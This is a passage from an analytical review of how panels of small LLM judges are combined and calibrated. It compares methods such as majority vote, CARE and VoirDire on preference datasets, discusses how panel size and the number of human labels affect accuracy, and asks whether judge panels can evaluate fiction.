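The tests covered 12 datasets and used only judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The method beat the other ways of combining judges on 11 of the datasets. The table shows accuracy on the four datasets of preferences between answers, where each panel had 20 judges. Most of the RewardBench 2 questions have checkable answers.

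| Dataset | Majority vote | Better version of CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| MT-Bench | 60.0% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.7% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

The final accuracy is not high, despite the large improvement over a majority vote. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a single Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with 62.5% of Chatbot Arena votes, close to the result of this panel of 20. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and prompts. The panel would probably have done better if all its models had instruction training and if the prompts had used the chat format that many of them were trained to use, instead of plain text.

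Some of the rewrites only swap the two answers, so part of the gain may come from correcting judges that favour one position. Judging every pair in both orders might achieve the same correction. The rewritten pairs need no human labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled answers to choose the types of rewrite and the method's settings. For Chatbot Arena, this took 15% of the sample, or 750 votes.

The two methods can be about equally good at limiting how much a panel's scores change when someone adds references to an answer. *VoirDire* reports a change of 0.234 points for its own method and 0.286 for CARE, but Zhao and colleagues had reported 0.233 for CARE on what appears to be the same test. For emojis and rich formatting, *VoirDire*'s method still does better, with a change of 0.304 points compared with the 0.375 that Zhao and colleagues reported for CARE.

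### Why small panels seem to gain more

Shin and Sala also varied the size of their panels. Going from two to 20 judges raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points on the six datasets of preferences and yes-or-no labels. Error also fell on five of the six rating datasets. This seems to conflict with Kohli, who found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

Part of the difference comes from starting with only two judges. With a correlation of 0.391, two judges are worth 1.44 effective votes and 20 are worth 2.37, so going from two to 20 should help even if most of the later additions contribute little. The small panels were also drawn at random from the pool, so a pair will often contain two poor judges, while the full panel always includes the best ones.

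The two studies also measured success differently. Kohli compared the panel with its best member. The main results in *VoirDire* compare ways of combining the same judges, so they don't show whether the panel beat its best member. A method can improve greatly on a majority vote and still do no better than the one judge a developer would have chosen.

The panels also differed in their range of ability. The nine-judge panel consisted of strong models with fairly similar error rates. The small-judge panels mixed models with under a billion parameters and models with up to 14 billion, so learning to ignore the weak ones helped much more. This gain comes from correcting for unequal ability and doesn't require the good judges to make different mistakes.

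Kohli argues that methods such as CARE face the same limit as simpler weighting, but did not test CARE. The argument relies on the finding that judges from the same family are only slightly more alike than judges from different families. This is strong evidence against relying on a mix of families, but weaker evidence against CARE, which looks for influences, such as length, that can affect judges from every family. A more direct test would be to run CARE and VoirDire on the nine judges' verdicts and include the best single judge in the comparison.

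### How many labels a panel needs

Human labels can replace assumptions about what the judges share, but larger panels need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compared two ways of using labels to combine up to seven judges, six of which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. The simpler method learns at most a few weights, while the more flexible one builds a table with a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts.

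A table of vote combinations can capture, for example, that one judge is reliable only when another disagrees with it, which a simple weighted vote can't express. But seven judges choosing between two answers can produce 128 combinations, or 2,187 if they can also declare a tie. Each new judge doubles the number, or triples it if ties are allowed. With 200 labels, most combinations would appear once or not at all.

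The simpler methods had lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The tables worked best with only some of the judges, typically two to four. On artificial data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts, the tables outperformed the simpler methods, but only with hundreds of labels. Their mean squared error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labels covered every combination.

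The benefit of more labels varied by task. The table below gives the mean squared error of the simpler methods with the fewest and the most labels tested. On the three datasets of pairwise preferences, a judge that always reported 50% confidence would have an error of 0.25.

| Dataset | Labels used for fitting | Error with fewest | Error with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 to 800 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
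| LLMBar | 20 to 300 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| SummEval | 32 to 800 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50 to 400 | 0.238 | 0.232 |

On Chatbot Arena votes, the combined judges did only slightly better than always predicting 50%. Their error of 0.232 is about what a single judge would score if it always reported 63% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Many individual small judges are roughly that accurate on similar votes. The judges may have provided little independent information about what users liked, or the votes may have been too noisy to predict much better.

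These counts also understate the number of labels needed, because they exclude those used to choose the judges and check the result. The Chatbot Arena experiment used 200 labels for each of these steps, in addition to those for fitting. When a moderate number of labels is available, the paper recommends using a quarter to choose judges, half to learn how to combine them and a quarter to select the final method.

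### Panels for advice and stories

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) report that a panel clearly outperformed a single judge on general helpfulness. Ten judges each scored chat answers on a different quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. The average of their scores explained 49.8% of the variation in preference scores, compared with 35.3% for the best single judge. A formula trained to combine the judges' scores explained 57.8%.

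The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the result is weak evidence about people. It also concerns a different use of several judges, in which each rates a different quality. If someone cares about both truth and clarity, their preferences will be easier to predict from scores for both than from a score for one. A single judge that rated all ten qualities might do just as well.

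Shared bias may also explain why the average of five large judges in Mukherjee and colleagues' study still agreed with people on subjective qualities less than a single person did.

None of the datasets used to test the panels in this section is devoted to fiction, and judges' errors on inference questions may not predict their errors on stories. Judges could differ more about stories because there are more reasons to like one, or less if they all favour the same polished style. The untrained judges in *Beyond Correctness* seemed to share tastes in some genres, but their scores by genre don't measure how correlated their errors on individual pairs were.

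Rewriting a text to check whether judges share a bias is also harder with fiction. Adding headings to medical advice doesn't change the advice itself, so a judge's score should stay about the same. But replacing ornate sentences in a story with plain ones may make the story better or worse. If the scores change, a developer can't tell whether the judges are reacting to a superficial feature or to a real difference in quality. In simulations, Shin and Sala found that rewrites that alter quality cause errors that collecting more pairs doesn't remove. For stories, people would first have to read both versions and say whether they liked them equally.
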